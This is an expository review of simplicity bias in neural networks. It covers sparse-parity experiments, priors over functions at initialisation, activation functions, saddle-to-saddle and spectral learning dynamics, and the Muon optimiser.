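Sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits, have low sensitivity regardless of input length. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs on the same 30,000 random 40-bit strings, with another 10,000 for validation. They created five datasets for each task, tuned both designs extensively and reported the best accuracy. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised well, while transformers struggled to fit even the training data. On the parity of four of the 40 bits, transformers generalised well, while LSTMs reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set but stayed close to 50 per cent on the validation set.

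The two targets have average sensitivities of 40 and 4, so sensitivity correctly predicts which one is easier for transformers to learn but gets the order wrong for LSTMs. LSTMs also did poorly on long inputs when the target was the dictator function, which copies a single bit and is simple by almost every measure. No ranking of functions by simplicity alone can predict the results for both architectures.

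LSTMs and Transformers can learn different rules from the same examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both on 15,000 strings of 30 bits, where the first bit decided whether the label was the parity of the whole string or the parity of four bits. The LSTMs fitted the entire training set, but on new strings they were nearly perfect where the full parity applied and at chance on the rest. The Transformers fitted only about 75 per cent of the training set, and on new strings they were nearly perfect on the four-bit parity and at chance on the full one.

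Transformers also coped with wrong labels. When 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were flipped, they still learned the sparse parity perfectly. But their advantage had limits:

- On 20-bit strings, both architectures learned both kinds of parity.
- With five relevant bits among 100, the transformers did not generalise well either.
- On strings of varying length, the two architectures performed about equally.
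- Neither architecture learned either kind of parity with plain SGD, and both needed Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

Bhattamishra and colleagues decline to attribute the sparse-parity result to a bias towards low sensitivity. They leave open how transformers find the four bits and why LSTMs memorise instead.

When inputs contain errors, a network can predict almost as well as possible without learning the true rule, a weakness that errors in the labels do not expose. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's bits at random before training. They trained 300 networks of each design at each noise level and tested them on clean strings. On majorities of three or five bits, learned from 2,000 examples, the median transformer beat the best LSTM at modest noise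 levels. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits among 20 more often than LSTMs did. On 3,200 randomly generated sparse functions, however, transformers usually failed to learn the true rule, even though their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

Noise can change which rule predicts best. If the label is the AND of three bits and a quarter of all bits are flipped, then when a learner sees 111, the chance that the original string was also 111 is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. The best prediction is therefore 0 even for 111, and always predicting 0 is more accurate on the noisy data than the true rule. Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are unusual because the true rule remains the best predictor under this kind of noise. Transformers' robustness on these two functions therefore does not extend to sparse functions in general.

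To test the role of the bias separately, Peters and colleagues built a target whose true rule predicted noisy data about as well as a much less sensitive rule. Transformers learned the less sensitive rule, and LSTMs memorised the training set. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity allowed transformers to learn the true rule, though only for a narrow range of settings. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity caused the failure on this target. The cause is less clear for the random functions, because the less sensitive rule usually also predicted the noisy data better, so any learner that minimised the loss would have favoured it.

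Transformers compare less favorably with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain fully connected networks). Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained both on parities that depended on half of the input bits. Transformers tolerated wrong labels better, as in the 2022 comparison, but had more trouble than MLPs as the parities grew. With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, both designs reliably learned parities on 16-bit inputs. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, MLPs learned parities on 22-bit inputs, while transformers did worse than they had with 8,000 examples. The table gives the transformer's average accuracy on 18-bit inputs, first with 10,000 steps for every training set size and then with the number of steps scaled to the size of the training set.

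| Training examples | Fixed steps: training | Fixed steps: test | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set when it had few examples and failed to fit it when it had many. At 8,000 examples both settings use the same number of steps, so the gap between 76 and 71 per cent presumably reflects variation between runs. With 80,000 examples and 100,000 steps, the transformer learned the rule perfectly. More data therefore made the parity easier to learn only when computation grew too. On larger parities, more data still slowed learning even when the number of steps grew with the data. With 22 bits, training accuracy was 90 per cent with 24,000 examples and 77 per cent with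 240,000.

The comparison between the two architectures is less controlled than the one between dataset sizes. Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the MLP and used a different learning rate and regularisation (measures against overfitting), so we cannot attribute the gap between them to attention alone.

### Grokking

A network that has memorised its training set may still learn the rule later. Alethea Power and colleagues named this pattern grokking in 2022, after seeing it in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed that such networks contain two competing solutions. Training reaches the memorised solution first, but the general solution fits the examples equally well with smaller weights. Training often includes a pressure towards small weights, which gradually shifts the network to the general solution. Memorising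 requires larger weights with every additional example, but the general rule does not, so the network should shift to the general solution only above a certain dataset size.

Results on sparse parity fit this account. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 5,000 examples of the parity of four bits among 40, training accuracy rose while validation accuracy stayed at chance, and validation accuracy caught up later. With 1,000 examples, the transformers memorised the training data in every run. The researchers did not compare the weights required by the memorising and generalising solutions, so these results are suggestive but do not test the explanation.

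Based on description length alone, the transformers should have learned the rule from 1,000 examples, but every run at that dataset size ended in memorisation. Listing 1,000 random labels takes 1,000 bits, while naming the four relevant bits takes only 16.5. The transformers did not find the shorter description within the training they received, though longer training might have changed the result.

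### Epiplexity

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in terms of description length. Among models that run within a fixed computing budget, the definition uses the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. Epiplexity is the number of bits in that model, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits needed for what the model fails to predict. A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss, which Marty and colleagues also used to estimate a rule's share of a prequential code.

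The output of a pseudorandom generator shows how epiplexity differs from older measures. Suppose a short program expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output, or its average uncertainty, is at most 128 bits, because only the seed is random. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is also small, because the program and the seed reproduce it. But if the generator is cryptographically secure, an observer with realistic computing power who doesn't have the seed can't predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. For that observer, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. A million copies of the same bit also have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny model predicts them all.

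Parity behaves similarly when the budget is too small. In Paren's runs on 18-bit inputs with fresh examples at every step, the transformer's accuracy stayed at 50 per cent. Each label takes about one bit to encode throughout training, so the loss curve is flat and the estimated epiplexity of the labels is near zero. When the same architecture has enough steps to learn the same rule, the loss falls and the estimate becomes positive.

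Limited computation also makes the order of prediction matter. With Shannon entropy, learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X, since H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y). Now let X be a pair of large prime numbers and Y their product. A learner that sees the primes first can predict the product by multiplying. A learner that sees the product first would have to factor it to predict the primes, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers. Finzi and colleagues cite a milder case in natural text, where language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse. (This is the order in which a model predicts the parts of each example, as distinct from a curriculum, which orders the examples.)

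Ordering training data in a way that makes prediction harder can teach a model more. Finzi and colleagues report that some orderings of the same data gave a higher training loss but also better performance on data from outside the training distribution and higher epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a model extracts. A short rule may be enough to predict data in an easy order, whereas a harder order can force the model to learn more structure, provided the task is not so hard that training makes no progress. Higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it also counts structure that the task does not need.

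## The bias in the architecture before training

A network with random weights computes some function. If random weights give simple functions far more often than complex ones, the network has a simplicity bias before it has seen any data. Researchers test for this by drawing the weights at random many times and recording which function each draw gives. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a draw gives the function f.

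For a very small network, one can count every case. A unit that answers 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise has 27 settings if w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. Twelve of these settings always answer 0, four always answer 1, and the other eleven each compute a different function. The two constant functions therefore take up more than half of the prior, and "exactly one input is 1" gets none of it. The four rules that fit the two-example training set (copying either input, AND and OR) have one setting each, so the prior does not favor any of them over the others.

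### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. (A ReLU passes a positive sum on unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.) Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up repeatedly in 10⁸ draws, whereas there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all functions were equally likely.

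The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the probability of the r-th most common function is proportional to 1/r. For 2¹²⁸ functions, the law gives P = 1/(88.7r), with no free parameters. The most common function should then appear in about 1.1 per cent of draws, and the thousandth most common in about one draw in 89,000. If the law held for every function, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, but the largest sample had 10¹⁰ draws, so most of that range is extrapolation.

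The common functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning that their truth tables were repetitive. The results agreed with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on how the network turns weights into functions, but not on f. The constant a sets how fast the ceiling falls as complexity rises, and b raises or lowers the whole ceiling. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of 1,024.

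The bound follows from a coding argument. A short program can, in principle, run the network on every setting of its weights and compute P(f) for every function. A good code based on these probabilities can specify f in about −log₂ P(f) bits. The shortest description of f cannot be longer than this codeword plus the program, so K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + b, where b is roughly the program's length. Rearranging gives the bound with a = 1, though a computable estimate of K may need a different value of a.

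The bound is only an upper limit, so it stops complex functions from being common but allows simple functions to be rare. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues point out, because a network that gave every function the same probability would also satisfy it. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling. Besides Lempel-Ziv complexity, probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function and with two measures based on sensitivity. Random convolutional networks, a standard design for images, showed a similar pattern when they labelled 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with complexity measured by an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes lie.

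### A network whose weights are a formula

Mingard (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes a kind of network with a measure of complexity built into its weights. The first-layer weights are restricted to −1, 0 and 1, so that each hidden unit computes one term of a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs). A weight of 1 means the term requires its input bit to be 1, −1 means it requires a 0, and 0 leaves the bit out. The output unit combines the terms with OR and may negate the result. The smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to compute a function is therefore the length of its shortest formula of this kind, counted in mentions of bits.

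Mingard drew 10⁸ random networks with four inputs and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. Functions with short formulas were much more common, but parities were rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. Every term in a formula for four-bit parity must include all four bits, so of the 3⁴ = 81 possible weight settings for a hidden unit, eight give a correct term and one leaves the unit unused. A network needs at least eight hidden units to express every function of four bits. The chance that eight random units all have one of those nine settings is (1/9)⁸, or about one in 43 million, and between them they must also supply all eight terms. Most other functions allow more terms that are redundant or shorter than necessary. A function's share of the prior depends on how many weight settings compute it, and the length of its shortest formula only roughly predicts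 that number.

Mingard trained these networks on seven inputs by random search, since gradient descent does not apply directly to weights that can take only three values. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits but never did better than chance on parities of six and seven bits. A penalty on non-zero weights strengthened the bias toward short formulas, because it multiplies the probability of a function with formula length K by about e^(−λK), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the network recovered the exact eight-term formula for four-bit parity. The trained network's bias therefore came partly from the architecture and partly from the penalty.

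### Weakening the bias

A correlation between the prior and good generalisation does not show that one causes the other. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, sought to change the prior and see whether generalisation changed too. They used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the random weights of a deep tanh network are large, each layer can magnify small differences between inputs, and the network becomes chaotic. Changing the standard deviation of the starting weights, σ_w, therefore changes the bias.

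Their network had seven input bits and ten layers of 40 units. In samples of 10⁸ draws, the preference for simple functions weakened as σ_w rose from 1 to 8. In a ReLU network the same change made almost no difference. They then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. The results depended on the complexity of the target:

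- On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than networks with σ_w = 1. They usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while the most common result at σ_w = 1 was usually simpler than the target.
- On very complex targets, both did badly.
- A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues estimated that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Even this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and the probability of each one falls roughly as 2^(−aK), so the chance of drawing a function of that complexity is about 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K). If a is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If a is 0.9, a draw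 is about 1,000 times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20. At σ_w = 1, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat.

The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), repeats the main experiments and also reports the same tendency in fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Errors rose with σ_w and with depth. When a quarter or half of the digit labels were wrong, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

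Gradient descent starts from the same random weights that define the prior, so a larger σ_w changes both the prior and the course of training. An advantage at σ_w = 1 could come from either, which weakens this intervention as a causal test.

### Activation functions set the level of complexity

The different behaviour of tanh and ReLU suggests that the bias belongs to particular components. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on random networks with continuous inputs. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of points and measured its outputs by the average frequency of their component waves, the average order of their component polynomials, and how well they compress. The three measures agreed closely.

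ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size. In networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian (bell-shaped) activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Part of the reason is that doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so rescaling doesn't change its shape, whereas a tanh unit with very large weights acts almost like a switch.

Other components shifted the bias too. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low whatever the activation function. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised complexity. The width of the layers made no difference. Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each wave. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but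 it was practically useless for generalisation.

The same components matter in transformers. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, generated fairly repetitive sequences of tokens. Replacing its activation functions with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, while using tanh or sine made them more complex.

To test whether the bias survives training, Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several integers and decide whether the sum, modulo M, fell in the lower part of its range. A smaller M makes the answer alternate more often. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4 but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies each unit's input. The best constant was larger for targets that alternated more rapidly. Other activation functions failed at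 every setting, so matching the network's bias to the target's complexity helped but did not guarantee generalisation.

If simple functions suit some tasks and not others, the best activation function should vary with the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for the best activation function for each dataset in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). They represented the function as a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve validation accuracy.

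On four image-classification datasets, the search helped little. Starting from a ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant very close to the widely used GELU. But when networks had to predict the same class numbers as quantities on a scale, learned activation functions clearly beat ReLUs, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

The study found three more kinds of task on which ReLUs fell short:

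- Tabular data. On 16 datasets, ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, and learned curves closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Some of the datasets did favour simple functions, and there ReLUs did well.
- Shortcuts. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either one predicted the label. ReLU networks used only the digit and scored at chance when they had to rely on the photograph. A learned curve shifted them towards the photograph, though with enough training they came to rely mainly on the digit again.
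- Algorithmic tasks. On modular addition, networks with a learned curve reached high test accuracy about ten times as fast and showed almost no grokking.

A curve tuned for a dataset has an advantage over an untuned one, so better accuracy alone does not show that ReLUs were too simple. The correlation between accuracy and measured complexity makes that explanation more likely for the regression and tabular tasks. But complexity does not fully explain the difference, because on one regression dataset learned curves and ReLUs reached different accuracies at the same complexity.

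### From random networks to trained ones

Some researchers conclude that the architecture, and not gradient descent, is the main source of the simplicity bias. Their argument has two premises:

1. Networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones.
2. Among the functions that fit the training data, training picks each one roughly in proportion to its probability under random weights.

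If both premises hold, the trained network inherits its preference for simple functions from the randomly initialized one. The first premise is well supported for ReLU networks but false for some other designs, so it applies to the architectures that developers happen to use, not to neural networks in general. Teney and colleagues suggest that these architectures became popular partly because their bias matched real data.

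The second premise holds exactly for a learner that guesses weights at random and stops at the first network that fits the whole training set S. If P(f) is the prior probability that random weights produce the function f, and P(S) is the sum of these probabilities over all functions that fit S, the learner ends up with f with probability P(f)/P(S) if f fits and 0 otherwise, which is the Bayesian posterior. This takes 1/P(S) guesses on average, which is too many for large datasets, so developers use gradient descent instead. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that stochastic gradient descent samples the weights that fit the data "close to uniformly".

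*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, a 2021 paper by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, tested the assumption by comparing the functions that SGD finds with the posterior on many datasets and architectures. Mingard and colleagues report that the two agree to first order. In their experiments on seven-bit functions, they also predicted what SGD would find without any training, by multiplying the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the data. (A function that is wrong on one input in eight has a chance of (7/8)⁶⁴, or about one in 5,000, of fitting 64 examples.) The prediction captured the main trends in what SGD found at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. That partly answers the worry about the weight-variance experiment, since the prior alone predicted the difference. But the comparison groups functions by complexity, so it cannot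 show that SGD finds equally complex functions in proportion to their prior probabilities. Most of the evidence also comes from one research group at Oxford.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew networks at random instead of training them with gradients, and found that those that happened to fit the training data generalised well. Teney and colleagues report that the result also holds with a different loss, but not with their network of waves, which has no preference for simple functions. Good generalisation therefore does not require gradient descent, at least on problems small enough for random search. Gradient descent might still add its own bias, because two procedures can reach similar accuracy through different functions.

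In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein made a more direct comparison, using small training sets, between random networks that fit the training data and networks trained by SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under both procedures, so Peleg and Hein attributed that effect to the architecture. Wider networks generalised better only when trained by SGD, so they attributed that benefit to the optimiser, which makes the effect of width a clear exception to the second premise.

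The advocates of the argument accept such exceptions. Mingard and colleagues separate why large networks generalise at all from what makes one network better than another, and claim to address only the first question. They expect SGD to matter for feature learning, in which hidden units learn to compute new quantities suited to the task. The 2023 preprint credited much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 to biases beyond simplicity, and the journal version specifies biases that come from the optimiser. Mingard also limits the Bayesian approximation to wide networks and links its breakdown to feature learning.

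Das, Beneventano and colleagues (May 2026) challenge the argument on larger networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, they trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 times a reference value. With SGD at a low learning rate, a nine-layer network fitted over 99.5 per cent of the training labels at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 hardly changed the gap. With Adam, the gap between the best and worst scales was only 4.3 percentage points. With a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, the gap vanished and accuracy reached 94.2 per cent, the highest in the study.

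Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from pressures during training, not from the prior at initialisation. Their results do not quite establish this. Training removed the effect of the scale of the starting weights, but all the networks at a given depth kept the same layers and activation functions throughout, so the architecture could still have contributed to the bias. In a related test in *Neural Redshift*, gradient descent started from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and still did not end at a complex solution.

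The failure of slow SGD may be the stronger evidence against the second premise. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant leaves the output almost unchanged. The prior over functions should therefore have been nearly the same at every weight scale. If training picked functions in proportion to that prior, test accuracy should also have been nearly the same, but it differed by about 26 points.

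The optimiser has less influence over which rule a network learns when the competing rules differ more in prior probability. Suppose two rules fit the training data, and the first is 10¹⁰ times as probable as the second under random weights. An optimiser that shifts the odds a thousandfold towards the second will still almost always end at the first. If the two are about equally probable, as AND and OR are in the unit with 27 settings, the same shift determines which one the network learns.

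## The bias added by gradient descent and the choice of optimiser

Gradient descent learns some regularities in a dataset much earlier than others. This order affects the finished network if training stops early, or if the regularities learned first already explain the labels. A network simple enough to solve by hand shows how such an order can arise.

### Strong patterns before weak ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a network with one hidden layer and no activation functions. It computes y = W₂W₁x, a linear map that a single matrix could also express. But the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights, so the network learns very differently from a single matrix.

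If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations between inputs and outputs contain everything this network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs, and its singular value s measures its strength. Suppose a network learns ten yes-or-no properties of some animals and plants. Nine separate animals from plants, and one separates large things from small ones. If the two distinctions are unrelated and each splits the items evenly, the animal-plant pattern is three times as strong as the size pattern, because strength is proportional to the square root of the number of properties.

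In suitable coordinates, each pattern passes through one weight p in the first layer and one weight q in the second, so the network's version of the pattern has strength a = pq. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the two weights as follows, where τ is the inverse of the learning rate:

τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a).

If p and q are equal, which is a reasonable approximation when both start small, these combine into

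τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The pattern grows slowly while a is near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as a approaches s. From a starting strength a₀, it reaches half its full strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 is half learned at about 1.33τ and a pattern of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached 1.4 per cent of its full strength.

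A single matrix would not learn strong patterns before weak ones. Its equation is τ da/dt = s − a, so every pattern is half learned at 0.69τ, whatever its strength. The delay for weak patterns comes from multiplying two small weights, and it shrinks when the weights start larger. With a₀ = 0.1, the strong pattern is half learned at 0.56τ and the weak one at 1.10τ, and the weak pattern is a quarter learned when the strong one is half learned.

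Because s adds up contributions from all the training examples, a pattern that occurs more often is also stronger. So the view that networks learn what is frequent is partly right for this network. It learns frequent patterns first, but how much earlier depends on the number of layers and the starting weights.

The formula also assumes starting weights for which the patterns do not compete for hidden units. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated by a branching process similar to a family tree. The formula was a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights and for a network with tanh units. They expected the agreement for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

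In this setting, a network with a wide enough hidden layer eventually learns every pattern, so the order of learning does not change the final result. If the hidden layer has only N units, the network ends up with the N strongest patterns.

### Plateaus and saddle points

The loss of such a network falls in steps. With two patterns of strength 3 and 1, the squared error is (3 − a₁)² + (1 − a₂)². It starts near 10, drops to about 1 when the network learns the strong pattern, and stays there until the network starts to learn the weak one. The error that remains during this plateau comes from the weak pattern, whose two weights change slowly because the gradient for each is proportional to the other and both are close to zero.

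If both weights were exactly zero, the gradient would also be zero and training would stop. A point with zero gradient is called a saddle point if, as here, some small change in the weights would still lower the loss. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes close to a series of saddle points, and the loss plateaus near each one.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this account beyond linear networks. They count hidden units, convolutional kernels and attention heads as "units", and call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few of them. In linear networks, the number of units needed is the rank of the map. In ReLU networks, training adds kinks to the function as it brings more units into use.

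Their argument has two main steps:

1. A wide network contains the stationary points of narrower ones. Adding a unit with zero weights, for example, leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. These points are usually saddles in the wider network.
2. A wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as a single unit.

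During training, a network can leave a saddle that corresponds to h units, behave for a while like a network with h + 1 units, and then approach the next saddle.

The reason a network recruits units one at a time depends on its architecture. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because patterns of different strength grow at different speeds. In a simplified form of attention, the cause is the starting weights. Each weight v grows roughly as dv/dt = v², which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), where v₀ is its starting value. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, then at t = 99 the first has reached 1 and the second has reached only about 0.01.

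The two causes lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the plateaus between steps in linear networks, but only shortened them in simplified attention. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting weights closer together. By contrast, adding hidden units to a linear network had little effect.

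Zhang and colleagues analyse the course of training only for two-layer networks, partly with heuristic arguments. They expect no saddle-to-saddle dynamics in networks with large random starting weights, and probably none in tanh networks in general. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that along the fastest way out of the first saddle, where all weights are zero, the weight matrices of the deeper layers are close to rank 1, although a few early layers can have a higher rank. They conjecture that a related measure of rank then rises from saddle to saddle. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics also include the plateaus that Abbe and colleagues observed when a network had to find several new variables at once.

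### Low frequencies before high ones

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. The explanation starts from the fact that a gradient step on one example also changes the output for other inputs. In a very wide network whose weights hardly move during training, a fixed function K(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, gives the size of this effect. If e(x) is the error at input x, then up to a constant

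de(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, x′) e(x′),

where the sum runs over the training examples x′. For ordinary networks K is typically largest when the two inputs are similar. If the error varies slowly, neighbouring examples push the output in the same direction and the error shrinks fast. If the error alternates between positive and negative from one example to the next, the pushes largely cancel.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training splits into separate components, the eigenfunctions of the kernel, and that the eigenvalue λₖ of each component sets its speed. Component k of the error decays as

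cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) · e^(−λₖt).

For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they showed that smoother components are easier to learn. If λₖ fell as 1/k², for instance, the ten-cycle wave would take 100 times as long as the one-cycle wave to shrink by the same fraction. In this regime all components start to shrink at once, without plateaus, unlike in the network with small starting weights.

The frequency of a wave affects how early a network learns it more than its amplitude does. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on a sum of ten waves, first with equal amplitudes and then with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. The networks learned the low frequencies first in both cases, so the rule that strong patterns come first fails here if strength means amplitude. When Rahaman and colleagues disturbed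 the weights of a trained network, the high frequencies suffered most, which suggests that they need finely tuned weights. Hahn and Rofin similarly found that transformers' solutions for parity are fragile.

Image classifiers learn in the same order. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) includes an experiment in which the boundary between classes in 100 small convolutional networks followed low frequencies first and higher ones only later, over 10,000 epochs. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured spectral bias in networks trained on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall, but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. A stronger preference for low frequencies everywhere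 would therefore not necessarily improve accuracy.

Spectral bias also occurs with optimisers other than plain gradient descent. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that researchers have found it with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which estimate the curvature of the loss. The kernel K depends on the architecture and the starting weights, so the architecture contributes to this bias too.

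### Means before covariances

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found that SGD starts by learning an essentially linear classifier. They left open which measure of complexity rises afterwards. One proposal, known as the distributional simplicity bias, is that a network learns to use statistics of increasing order, separating classes first by their means, then by their covariances, and only later by higher moments.

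Maria Refinetti and colleagues tested the idea in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022). They trained networks on a series of synthetic datasets that approximated the real data more and more closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on the real data as networks trained on it. The details missing from the synthetic data therefore made little difference at that stage.

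In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the experiment by training image classifiers on real data and testing them on synthetic data at many points during training.

One test edited images of one class to match the statistics of another. A simple version gives each pixel position the distribution of values it has in the target class, while leaving the correlations between pixels largely intact. A photograph of a Pekinese edited this way towards the goldfish class is still recognisably a dog, with slightly reddish fur. Between roughly steps 16 and 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign such images to the target class, and the effect peaked around step 512.

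The other test removed the higher-order statistics. Belrose and colleagues generated images that had the means and covariances of a class but were otherwise as random as possible. The versions made from CIFAR-10 look nothing like aeroplanes or cats to a human viewer. Early in training, networks still classified them largely according to the class that supplied the statistics. This ability later disappeared, so the networks' loss on these images fell and then rose again.

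Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. A network could fail on the random images simply because they look strange, but the grafted images look almost normal, and the network's mistakes on them follow the means and covariances.

To explain why networks learn the low-order moments of the data first, Belrose and colleagues write the expected loss as a sum over all the moments. The term for moments of order n contains the factor 1/n!, so high-order moments should contribute little at the start of training. This argument assumes that the network's derivatives are well behaved at initialisation, and it does not prove that the network must learn the moments in order.

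Parity on three or more bits is hard to learn partly because networks learn from means and covariances first, and these are the same for both classes.

### How Muon changes the order

If the order comes from gradient descent, another optimiser might change it. Muon, introduced by Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2024, has become popular because it trains networks quickly, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how the optimiser affects what networks learn.

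Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix's gradient as G = USVᵀ, where S holds the strengths of the gradient's separate directions. Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηG, where η is the learning rate. Muon replaces every nonzero strength with 1, so it changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ. If a gradient has one direction of strength 3 and another of strength 0.01, gradient descent moves 300 times as far along the stronger one, while Muon moves equally far along both.

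The full Muon algorithm averages gradients over successive steps and approximates the decomposition. In their theory, Dragutinović and colleagues use a simplified version with the exact decomposition and no averaging.

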